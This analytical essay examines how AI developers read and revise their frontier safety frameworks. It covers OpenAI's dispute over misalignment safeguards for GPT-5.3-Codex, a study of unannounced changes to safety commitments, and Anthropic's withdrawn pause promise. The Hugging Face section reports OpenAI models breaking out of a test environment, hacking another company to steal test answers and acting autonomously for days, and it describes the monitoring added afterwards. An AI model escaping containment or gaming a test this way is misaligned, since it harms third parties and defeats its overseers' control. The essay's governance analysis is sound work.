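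That isn't conclusive, because policy documents often contain redundancies, and this one has a second. In the table of Research Categories, OpenAI says it may respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. If it does require one, a High cyber model with long-range autonomy is already covered, and the disputed bullet adds little on OpenAI's reading. But OpenAI headed that column "Potential response", so the drafters may have meant the cyber bullet to make the report a firm requirement.

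Overall the strict reading fits the document better, but a careful person could still arrive at OpenAI's.

OpenAI had rated the model High only as a precaution, so it could also have argued that a precautionary rating doesn't trigger the full list of safeguards. It does not seem to have done so. Instead it wrote that the rating activated "the associated safeguards", and Fortune (2026) quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

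### What the choice of reading changes

The readings are closer in practice than they seem from the argument. On either one, OpenAI could let its staff use a High cyber model widely, with no further protection against misalignment, if it showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But under the strict reading, OpenAI must establish the lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group then assesses. Under OpenAI's reading, it needs no such report unless somebody finds that the model is autonomous.

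The readings give opposite results when nobody has a good test, and nobody had one in February 2026. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had been relying on proxies.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could discover bad behavior without being able to stop it. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It also said the monitoring gave some sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment, which might have supported the claim about sound values, but it didn't present this as a way of meeting the standard. If the strict reading is right, OpenAI almost certainly did not meet the standard.

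The bullet limits internal use and would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from selling the model. The strict reading would have hindered OpenAI's own engineers, who were already relying on the model. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

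The proxy OpenAI named was Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on it, against 64% for the previous Codex model and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, OpenAI gave no score above which it would have called a model autonomous, so outsiders can't tell how such a strong result supports the finding that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous.

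Other results in the system card are mixed. In OpenAI's simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios and its predecessor 53%. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested it on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios designed to be realistic, it solved none. It also failed the simulated-network scenario that most required it to avoid detection. Since OpenAI's definition requires enough independent action to cause High-level harm, the company may well have been right that the model fell short.

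Still, the finding fits poorly with the cyber rating. A model can be rated High if it can automate attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. Long-range autonomy means carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction, so a model that might be able to automate attacks might also have long-range autonomy, for much the same reasons. Yet OpenAI, unsure about both, assumed the model had the cyber capability but not the autonomy.

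Mowshowitz argues that even if OpenAI is right about the clause, a company that can't rule out autonomy should act as though the model has it. The framework contains no such rule for Research Categories, so his objection is more about consistency than wording. But it is the hardest objection for OpenAI to answer, because it doesn't depend on who is right about the table.

### A reader who saw the same doubt in April 2025

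At least one reader noticed the ambiguity before February 2026, which is evidence that OpenAI didn't invent it then. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies closely, summarized the framework when it came out. His *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that a High cyber rating triggers security controls, misuse safeguards for external deployment, and "probably" misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. A footnote to "probably" reads, "Maybe the misalignment safeguards are only if there's also 'Long-range Autonomy' capabilities". He added that it wasn't clear.

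In another footnote he worked through the entry on long-range autonomy and the claim about lack of autonomous capability, and called the result "confusing". He also doubted whether OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy at all.

Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman raised the same doubt that OpenAI later relied on, which is good evidence that the ambiguity was real. He had no wish to excuse OpenAI, since he called the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same post. Calvin and Mowshowitz therefore overstated their case when they denied any ambiguity.

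But "probably" means he thought the strict reading was more likely. He also wrote that the new misalignment rules were "only clearly triggered by cyber capabilities", which again treats the cyber rating as the trigger. His doubt is about what the text says, so it can't show that OpenAI's drafters meant to include an autonomy condition, as OpenAI now claims. Drafts or internal comments from early 2025 would be much better evidence of what they meant.

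His post also makes it harder to excuse OpenAI for noticing so late. The company may never have seen the post, but it knew the clause would soon matter. OpenAI said in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". That was an obvious time to reread the requirements that crossing it would trigger. So Midas's fallback argument, that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, holds even if the rule was ambiguous.

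### What the Hugging Face incident adds

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that a pair of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that the company had not released. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their cyber abilities fully, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

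Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, connected this to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said its model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly" had it, and asked, "so where are the safeguards now".

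We can infer little about GPT-5.3-Codex from the incident, because the models involved were newer and abilities can change a lot between releases, as the jump from 53% to 80% in OpenAI's simulated networks shows. An event in July 2026 also can't show what a sentence written in April 2025 meant.

If OpenAI's newer models have long-range autonomy, they meet OpenAI's own condition, and both readings of the clause require misalignment safeguards before its staff use the models on a large scale. Even then, the clause may not have covered the test, because an evaluation is not obviously a "large-scale internal deployment".

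The incident also shows a practical weakness in OpenAI's reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If safeguards become compulsory only once a developer recognizes that a model is autonomous, they will come too late whenever the developer underestimates the model. That is a strong reason to write the strict version into the next framework, but it isn't evidence that the existing framework already contained it.

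OpenAI has since tightened its practice. The Next Web describes new monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, OpenAI replayed internal sessions in which a long-running model had taken misaligned actions, and found that new monitoring caught considerably more of them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's measures for internal deployment.

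The promised clarification took longer. In September, when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical, it still pointed readers to the April 2025 framework. By then, the Frontier Governance Framework had become the document that counts under California's law. It repeats the High cyber threshold almost word for word but leaves out the bullet on misalignment safeguards, so the same dispute today would mostly concern a voluntary promise.

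### Is it a frontier model, and has the company released it?

Nobody disputed that the Preparedness Framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex. In other cases, a developer has argued that its promises did not cover a model or launch at all.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and told the news site TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A day after the release, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally. The framework lists o1 and o3 as examples but doesn't define "frontier." If the word means the most capable models available, OpenAI had a reasonable case that GPT-4.1 didn't qualify, because its o-series models were stronger at difficult reasoning.

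But OpenAI's own usage at the time was broader. When it announced version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", and listed earlier systems for which it had done so. One was o3-mini, which it had marketed as a small, cheap model. GPT-4.1 was released before that announcement and so could not have broken the promise, but the announcement is still good evidence of how OpenAI used the word that week. "Frontier" was ambiguous, and the evidence leans somewhat against OpenAI. The company no longer chooses what the word means for its legal duties, because the Frontier Governance Framework adopts the definition in California's law. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still does not define the word.

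Google's case was weaker. In March 2025, it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and published the card about three weeks later. Few people would say that a company hasn't released a model when anyone can open it in a browser. "Experimental" describes how finished a product is, but the danger of misuse depends on who can use it. A company can sensibly run a trial before it finishes its paperwork if it gives the model to a few dozen testers.

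Google has since faced a similar complaint, which Gallagher describes from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

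The wording there leaves Google little room for interpretation. A score that more than doubles is far from the borderline cases where people can argue about what "material" means. If the commitment concerns what the update can do, the underlying model doesn't matter much either.

xAI went further. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a coding model that acts on its own may be more likely to escape human control, so the purpose of the limit gives no obvious reason to exempt it. Unless the framework exempts coding models somewhere, xAI was adding an exception to a clear rule, which is a revision however the company describes it.

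### Telling ambiguity from inconvenience

People who already know which model a clause affects will find it hard to read the clause impartially. OpenAI's supporters will look at the middle column of the table, and its critics will look at the right-hand one. Readers can avoid this by deciding what the clause means before they learn what depends on it.

Somebody could test whether the cyber clause is ambiguous by giving the whole framework, with OpenAI's name removed, to twenty people who have not followed the dispute. They would decide which of three invented models, all High in cybersecurity, need misalignment safeguards before the company's staff use them widely. Tests show that Model A can't act alone for long and that Model B can, but nobody has a reliable test for Model C. Model C matters most because it is the closest to GPT-5.3-Codex. If nineteen people say that it needs the safeguards,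 "ambiguous" is a poor description of the clause, but if twelve say yes and eight say no, the wording really is ambiguous.

A second group of twenty could answer the same questions after learning one more fact, that the strict answer would stop the company's engineers from using their best coding tool. Both groups read the same wording, so if many more people in the second group find the clause unclear, the inconvenience is influencing how they read it.

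One person can do a rougher version by writing down, on the day a framework comes out, what each clause requires. Stein-Perlman did more or less this, and his summary is useful ten months later because he wrote it before he could know whom it would help.

Anyone searching for earlier readers like him should check that they raised the same doubt, rather than just complaining that the document was vague. A doubt from a critic of the company is stronger evidence than one from a consultant it pays. The search should also include people who summarized the clause without noticing a problem, because a determined reader can find something to doubt in almost any sentence. If one of three careful summaries hedges, that suggests real ambiguity, but a single hedge among fifty suggests an unusually suspicious reader.

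The same search would help with the arguments about scope. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the useful evidence would be a statement from before March 2025 that Google's promises about new releases did not cover experimental ones. For GPT-4.1, it would be a list of frontier models that OpenAI or anyone else drew up before its release.

An ambiguous clause doesn't entitle a developer to the reading it prefers. OpenAI could have followed the strict reading until it published clearer wording. It could still have released GPT-5.3-Codex to customers on 5 February while limiting its own staff's use of the model until its monitoring could stop harmful actions as well as record them.

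## How often do developers say what they changed?

An outsider who wants to check a developer's reading of its policy against earlier versions has to know what changed. Few people compare two long documents line by line, so most rely on the developer's own account of the revision, such as an announcement, a changelog or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). If the developer leaves out a change, these readers will probably assume that the current wording was always there.

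In a September 2026 study, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often developers say what they changed. Zhu gathered 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and whatever the companies had published about their revisions. The 43 versions include files that a company had replaced without a new version number. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, checking what had happened to each one and whether the company had mentioned it.

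### What counts as a silent change

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, from "we must" down to "we may". A change to a commitment is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what the developer must do about a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. If a change strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another, Zhu counts it as a weakening.

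A change counts as announced if someone reading only the company's account would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta announced one of its largest changes plainly, writing in the change log of its April 2026 framework that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

A company partly announces a change if it mentions the commitment, or the group the commitment belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so readers learn that the schedule changed but not that the discussions became less frequent.

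A change is silent if the company published an account of its changes but didn't identify that one, even in general terms. The term describes the published record and implies nothing about motive. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI didn't mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

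Zhu reports two rates. The strict rate treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. OpenAI made 42 material changes between its first framework and version 2. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and left 10 silent, so:

Strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 57%

Lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

The table adds up Zhu's counts for each developer. Anthropic's row covers its changes from version 1.0 to 2.0 and from 2.2 to 3.0. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

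| Developer | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 165 | 63 | 63 | 39 | 62% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 59 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| All six | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |
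| xAI | 88 | no account | no account | no account | – | – |

Developers fully announced only about a third of their material changes. For another third, they named the general area but didn't say what had changed.

The totals leave out xAI, which has no rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Leaving it out makes the industry look better than it is. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

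### Essays, lists and redlines

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but on the strict measure it did not mention 67% of that revision's 86 material changes. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of its version 3.1 omitted a smaller share, 48%. Across the eight revisions with an account, the share of changes omitted was only weakly correlated with the account's length (−0.24), but it tended to fall as the company listed more separate items (−0.58).

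Itemized changelogs had a strict rate of 61%, compared with 70% for accounts written as prose. That difference could easily be chance. Three of the eight accounts were prose, and when Zhu tried all 56 ways of picking three accounts from the eight, about 13% produced a gap at least as large. A list also doesn't help much if its items are vague, as Microsoft's six were.

Redlines did much better. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes them, and it has done so for five revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, separately from the other 12 pairs. It contained 61 commitments and five material changes, and the redline marked all five. Anthropic's prose description of the same revision left out two of the five on the strict measure and one on the lenient measure.

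Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. This one had 15 blocks of edits, six of them purely editorial, and Anthropic did not label the important ones. Sorting 15 edits is easy enough, but Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. That version rewrote much of the policy, so a redline might have been nearly unreadable.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each change. Current rules require less. California requires a justification within thirty days of a material change, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can probably satisfy both by writing that it made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", without saying which safeguards it stopped promising. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions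 before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. These revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they give no sign that it helped.

### Are companies quieter about weakening a promise?

When developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework 75% of the time. Excluding changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others lowers this to 70%. These figures leave out 173 new commitments, so a revision can weaken most of the existing commitments it changes and still make the framework stricter overall. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11.

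Companies failed to mention weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, at 33% and 30% on the lenient measure. But they partly announced 37% of weakenings and only 22% of strengthenings, so when they weakened something they were more likely to name the topic without saying whether the change was a weakening or a strengthening. The strict measure counts these partial announcements as silent, which raises the figures to 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Taken alone, that gap could suggest that companies hide bad news.

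Much of the strict gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings. Without Google DeepMind, Zhu's counts give 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first, but several of those comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI's, for example, includes only two strengthenings. The evidence that Google DeepMind is quieter about weakening its promises is therefore fairly strong, but it is suggestive at best for developers in general.

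### How solid are the numbers?

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. The first pass and the checks used versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Anthropic's strict rate is close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism, but agreement among Claude models can't rule out a shared bias. Zhu has published the material needed to repeat the coding, which a few people or another company's model could do.

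The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a sample of changes, two Claude models that had not done the original coding scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes for announcement, below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, the distinction the strict rate depends on. Even so, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% on the sample, compared with 58% for Zhu's.

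The lenient rate has a different weakness. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems safe to conclude that developers fail to explain most material changes clearly, but how many they fail to mention at all is much less certain.

Both rates also depend on how finely a policy is divided into commitments. Suppose a company deletes a paragraph containing three security promises and mentions only one of them in its changelog. Two of the three deletions are silent if each promise counts as a commitment, but the whole deletion is announced if the paragraph counts as one. When Zhu recounted by section, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The original,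 higher rates are the relevant ones for someone who cares about a particular clause.

### Four ways to lose the old wording

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, so that progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". That September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) limited the threshold to a model that "has been used" in this way and replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. The new framework's "Past Updates and Changes" section lists only the dates of earlier versions.

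Removing "2x" makes the threshold harder to check, though not necessarily harder to reach, since a "substantial" acceleration could be less than a doubling. Removing "can" loosens the policy more clearly, because a model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody has yet used for it, met the old threshold and doesn't meet the new one. "Sharpened" describes neither change well. In the same announcement, the company did strengthen its policy in another way, by extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

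Version 3.1 kept the looser threshold but came with an itemized changelog, in which Google DeepMind reports that it "included description of our internal governance structure". The description improves on version 3.0, which refers only to an "appropriate governance function". But version 2.0 had named three internal councils that might approve the response when a model triggered an alert, and the new description names none. A changelog usually compares a version only with the one before it, so a company can remove something in one revision, restore part of it in the next, and truthfully report an addition.

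Meta changed the wording of its framework without issuing a new version. The framework that Meta (2025) published in February 2025, labelled version 1.1, covered its most advanced models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models available. Zhu found that by late March Meta had replaced the file with a different one under the same label. The new file omitted the words "match or", so it no longer covered a model that only equalled the best available. Another edit changed the conditions under which Meta would withhold a model.

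In its 2026 change log, Meta lists the February 2025 framework as the "initial version", doesn't mention the replacement file, and gives the old definition of a frontier model as one that would "exceed" the most advanced. Readers who rely on the log wouldn't know that "match" had been there. But Meta openly reported dropping "Do not release", a far more embarrassing change, in the same log, which makes a plan to hide the smaller change seem less likely, though still possible. Meta's press announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", so how candid the company seems depends partly on which account one reads.

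Replacing files in this way is usually harmless. Zhu found nine replaced files across all the developers, and only Meta's contained material changes. The others had minor corrections, such as to a surname or punctuation.

xAI's readers have no account to check. An assessment of all twelve frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened commitments without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI's draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. By August it promised only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, and this too became something it "may" do.

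In June 2026, xAI dropped its limit on how often a model could lie on the MASK test, a limit it had exempted its coding model from the year before. xAI now promises instead to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with "a margin of security". California law already required justification for material changes, but Zhu found no published account of the revision. The law doesn't define a material change, but it would be hard to argue that replacing a numerical limit with a judgment about what is acceptable isn't one.

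Anthropic published a changelog for the separate framework it uses for legal compliance, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, the first three versions were no longer on the website that had hosted them. In one entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Without the old text, nobody outside the company can tell whether the revision raised or lowered the threshold.

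Before version 3.0, Anthropic's main policy described planned security audits, which Anthropic expected to include regular testing by "industry-renowned" independent experts. The main policy no longer has that passage, and the compliance framework now says more generally that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 didn't connect the two, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had dropped the audits.

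Stelling and colleagues nevertheless cite version 3.0 as an example of a revision that a company explained, because Anthropic gave long public reasons for removing its promise to pause unilaterally. This is compatible with Zhu's finding that Anthropic did not mention most of the revision's changes. The company explained the change everybody would notice but not many smaller ones, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but that no threshold covered yet.

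### Why would a company leave changes out?

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. The first comes from Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. She used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how specialists in a large organization each see their own part of the work, so nobody sees how the small departures add up. In an AI company, the people who write the changelog may remember that they "simplified the security section" without noticing that they also removed four separate promises. This would explain gaps in the record, but not why the gaps should favor the company.

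The other explanation is that organizations show outsiders the structures that outsiders approve of, while the actual work goes on independently of them. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later called it organizational hypocrisy. A company that did this would advertise its new safeguards and say little about the ones it had loosened. Zhu thinks this explanation better fits the difference in disclosure between weakenings and strengthenings. It does fit how Google DeepMind wrote about its thresholds, but the difference is small when that company is excluded, so structural secrecy may be enough to explain most of the silence elsewhere.

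Neither explanation requires an intent to deceive. Employees who spent months on a new safeguard will naturally want to write about it, and may hardly think about a sentence that a colleague trimmed. Companies may also simply not notice everything they weaken. Shortening a policy removes many details at once, each of which was a small commitment, whereas a company usually strengthens a commitment on purpose and remembers doing it. Comparing published texts can't show what the writers knew, though internal drafts and emails could.

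### What a silent change means for a later reading

Suppose the invented company with 200 pharmaceutical customers originally promised outside testing before any "release to outside customers". It later shortened this to "release" without mentioning the edit, and now argues that "release" means a launch to the general public.

That argument is plausible to someone who has only the current framework, but the old version shows that the promise once clearly covered these customers. The old version doesn't settle what the new wording means, and the company could even argue that it deleted "to outside customers" to narrow the promise. If so, it revised the policy and can't claim that the policy always had the narrower meaning. It also can't fairly expect customers or legislators to have known about the change, since it never told them.

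In Zhu's data, 78% of material changes to existing commitments in revisions with an account were weakenings, compared with 82% of those that were silent on the strict measure. So learning that a company failed to announce a change clearly should make an outsider only slightly more confident that the change was a weakening. Silence is even weaker evidence of bad faith, because it is too common to show whether a company was careless or deceptive. The evidence of bad faith is stronger if the company announced the strengthenings in a revision but none of the weakenings, or if it soon relied on the wording it had quietly changed.

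A clause can easily change without appearing in the changelog, so an outsider checking a reading should compare the texts directly, going back to the first version that contained the promise. Zhu has published the collected frameworks with digital fingerprints that show whether anyone has altered a file, and the Midas Project logs edits that companies don't announce. With these resources the comparison takes an afternoon, but only if somebody saved the old text. Zhu could not find the text of three versions of Anthropic's compliance framework.

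## Can a developer reread an old promise as conditional?

People now disagree about what Anthropic's promise to pause originally meant. In September 2023 the company promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise for most situations. Critics said Anthropic had broken a commitment. Defenders answered that it had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned readers that it might do so if its rivals were less careful.

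### The pause commitment, version by version

| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | What competitors' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its ability to scale up models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures | In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed security Anthropic did not yet have | If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own |
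| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When Anthropic is clearly ahead, or when all relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match | Outside those two cases, Anthropic has no stated duty to delay |

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Under that version, if tests showed that a model in training was close to the next level of danger and the protections for that level weren't ready, training would stop until they were. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

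Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company put the change in the document before acting on it. Anthropic expected most amendments to be "incremental", such as adding a new level.

The emergency clause was narrow. Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" racing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defense. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible. It viewed ordinary competition differently. In a footnote on measuring a model's danger, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" create such risk.

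In October 2024, Anthropic made the pause less automatic. By then it was preparing stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If a model needed them before they were ready, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" and were quicker to set up, such as keeping the model on an isolated network. Anthropic would withdraw or delete the model only if those measures weren't enough. It kept a firm stop for training, saying "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic left both provisions unchanged in version 2.2.

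The clause about rivals changed more. It had been written for a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but the new version covered competitors in general. In another footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if any developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate. The changelog listed eleven other changes but not this one. In it, Anthropic said it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

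In version 3.0, Anthropic put the duty to delay in an appendix on competitors. The duty covers "highly capable" models, originally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has or will soon have such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. This delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, until its own protections are at least as good.

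Both duties depend on evidence about competitors, so a lack of evidence tends to favor carrying on. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. Under version 1.0, uncertainty had the opposite effect, because Anthropic had to stop if its own protections weren't ready, whatever it knew about competitors. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, make a similar point in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They write that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

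Anthropic has since changed what triggers these duties. Under version 3.1, a model could also count as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The policy still included the appendix on competitors in July 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

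Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of the later safeguards. The research institute RAND describes its highest security level for AI models as "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

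Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if a careful developer pauses and careless ones don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal capacity. He argued that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause, so staff had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. He also thought that a company that paused alone, before it could prove the danger to others, would look alarmist and mostly help its competitors.

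Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote about rivals when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures, such as regular public reports on risk. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

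That is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, which Williams and Freund already thought likely. But version 3.0 doesn't remove the temptation they describe. Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to press for regulation. These checks are useful, but a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to say the argument played only a minor role.

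A fourth option was to keep the old promise in force and publish version 3.0 as the plan Anthropic would follow if it ever invoked the footnote. Karnofsky didn't think this would have been clearly wrong. His main objection was that employees would have had two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and one based on whatever it took to keep risk low.

### Does a power to amend make a promise conditional?

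Suppose a bank offers a savings account that pays 4% and reserves the right to change the rate after giving notice. Until it gives notice, it owes 4%. If it pays only 2% in March, it can't justify that in June by saying the rate was always subject to change. If it gives notice before cutting the rate, it has kept to its terms, but customers still have a fair complaint if the bank's staff told them the rate was locked in.

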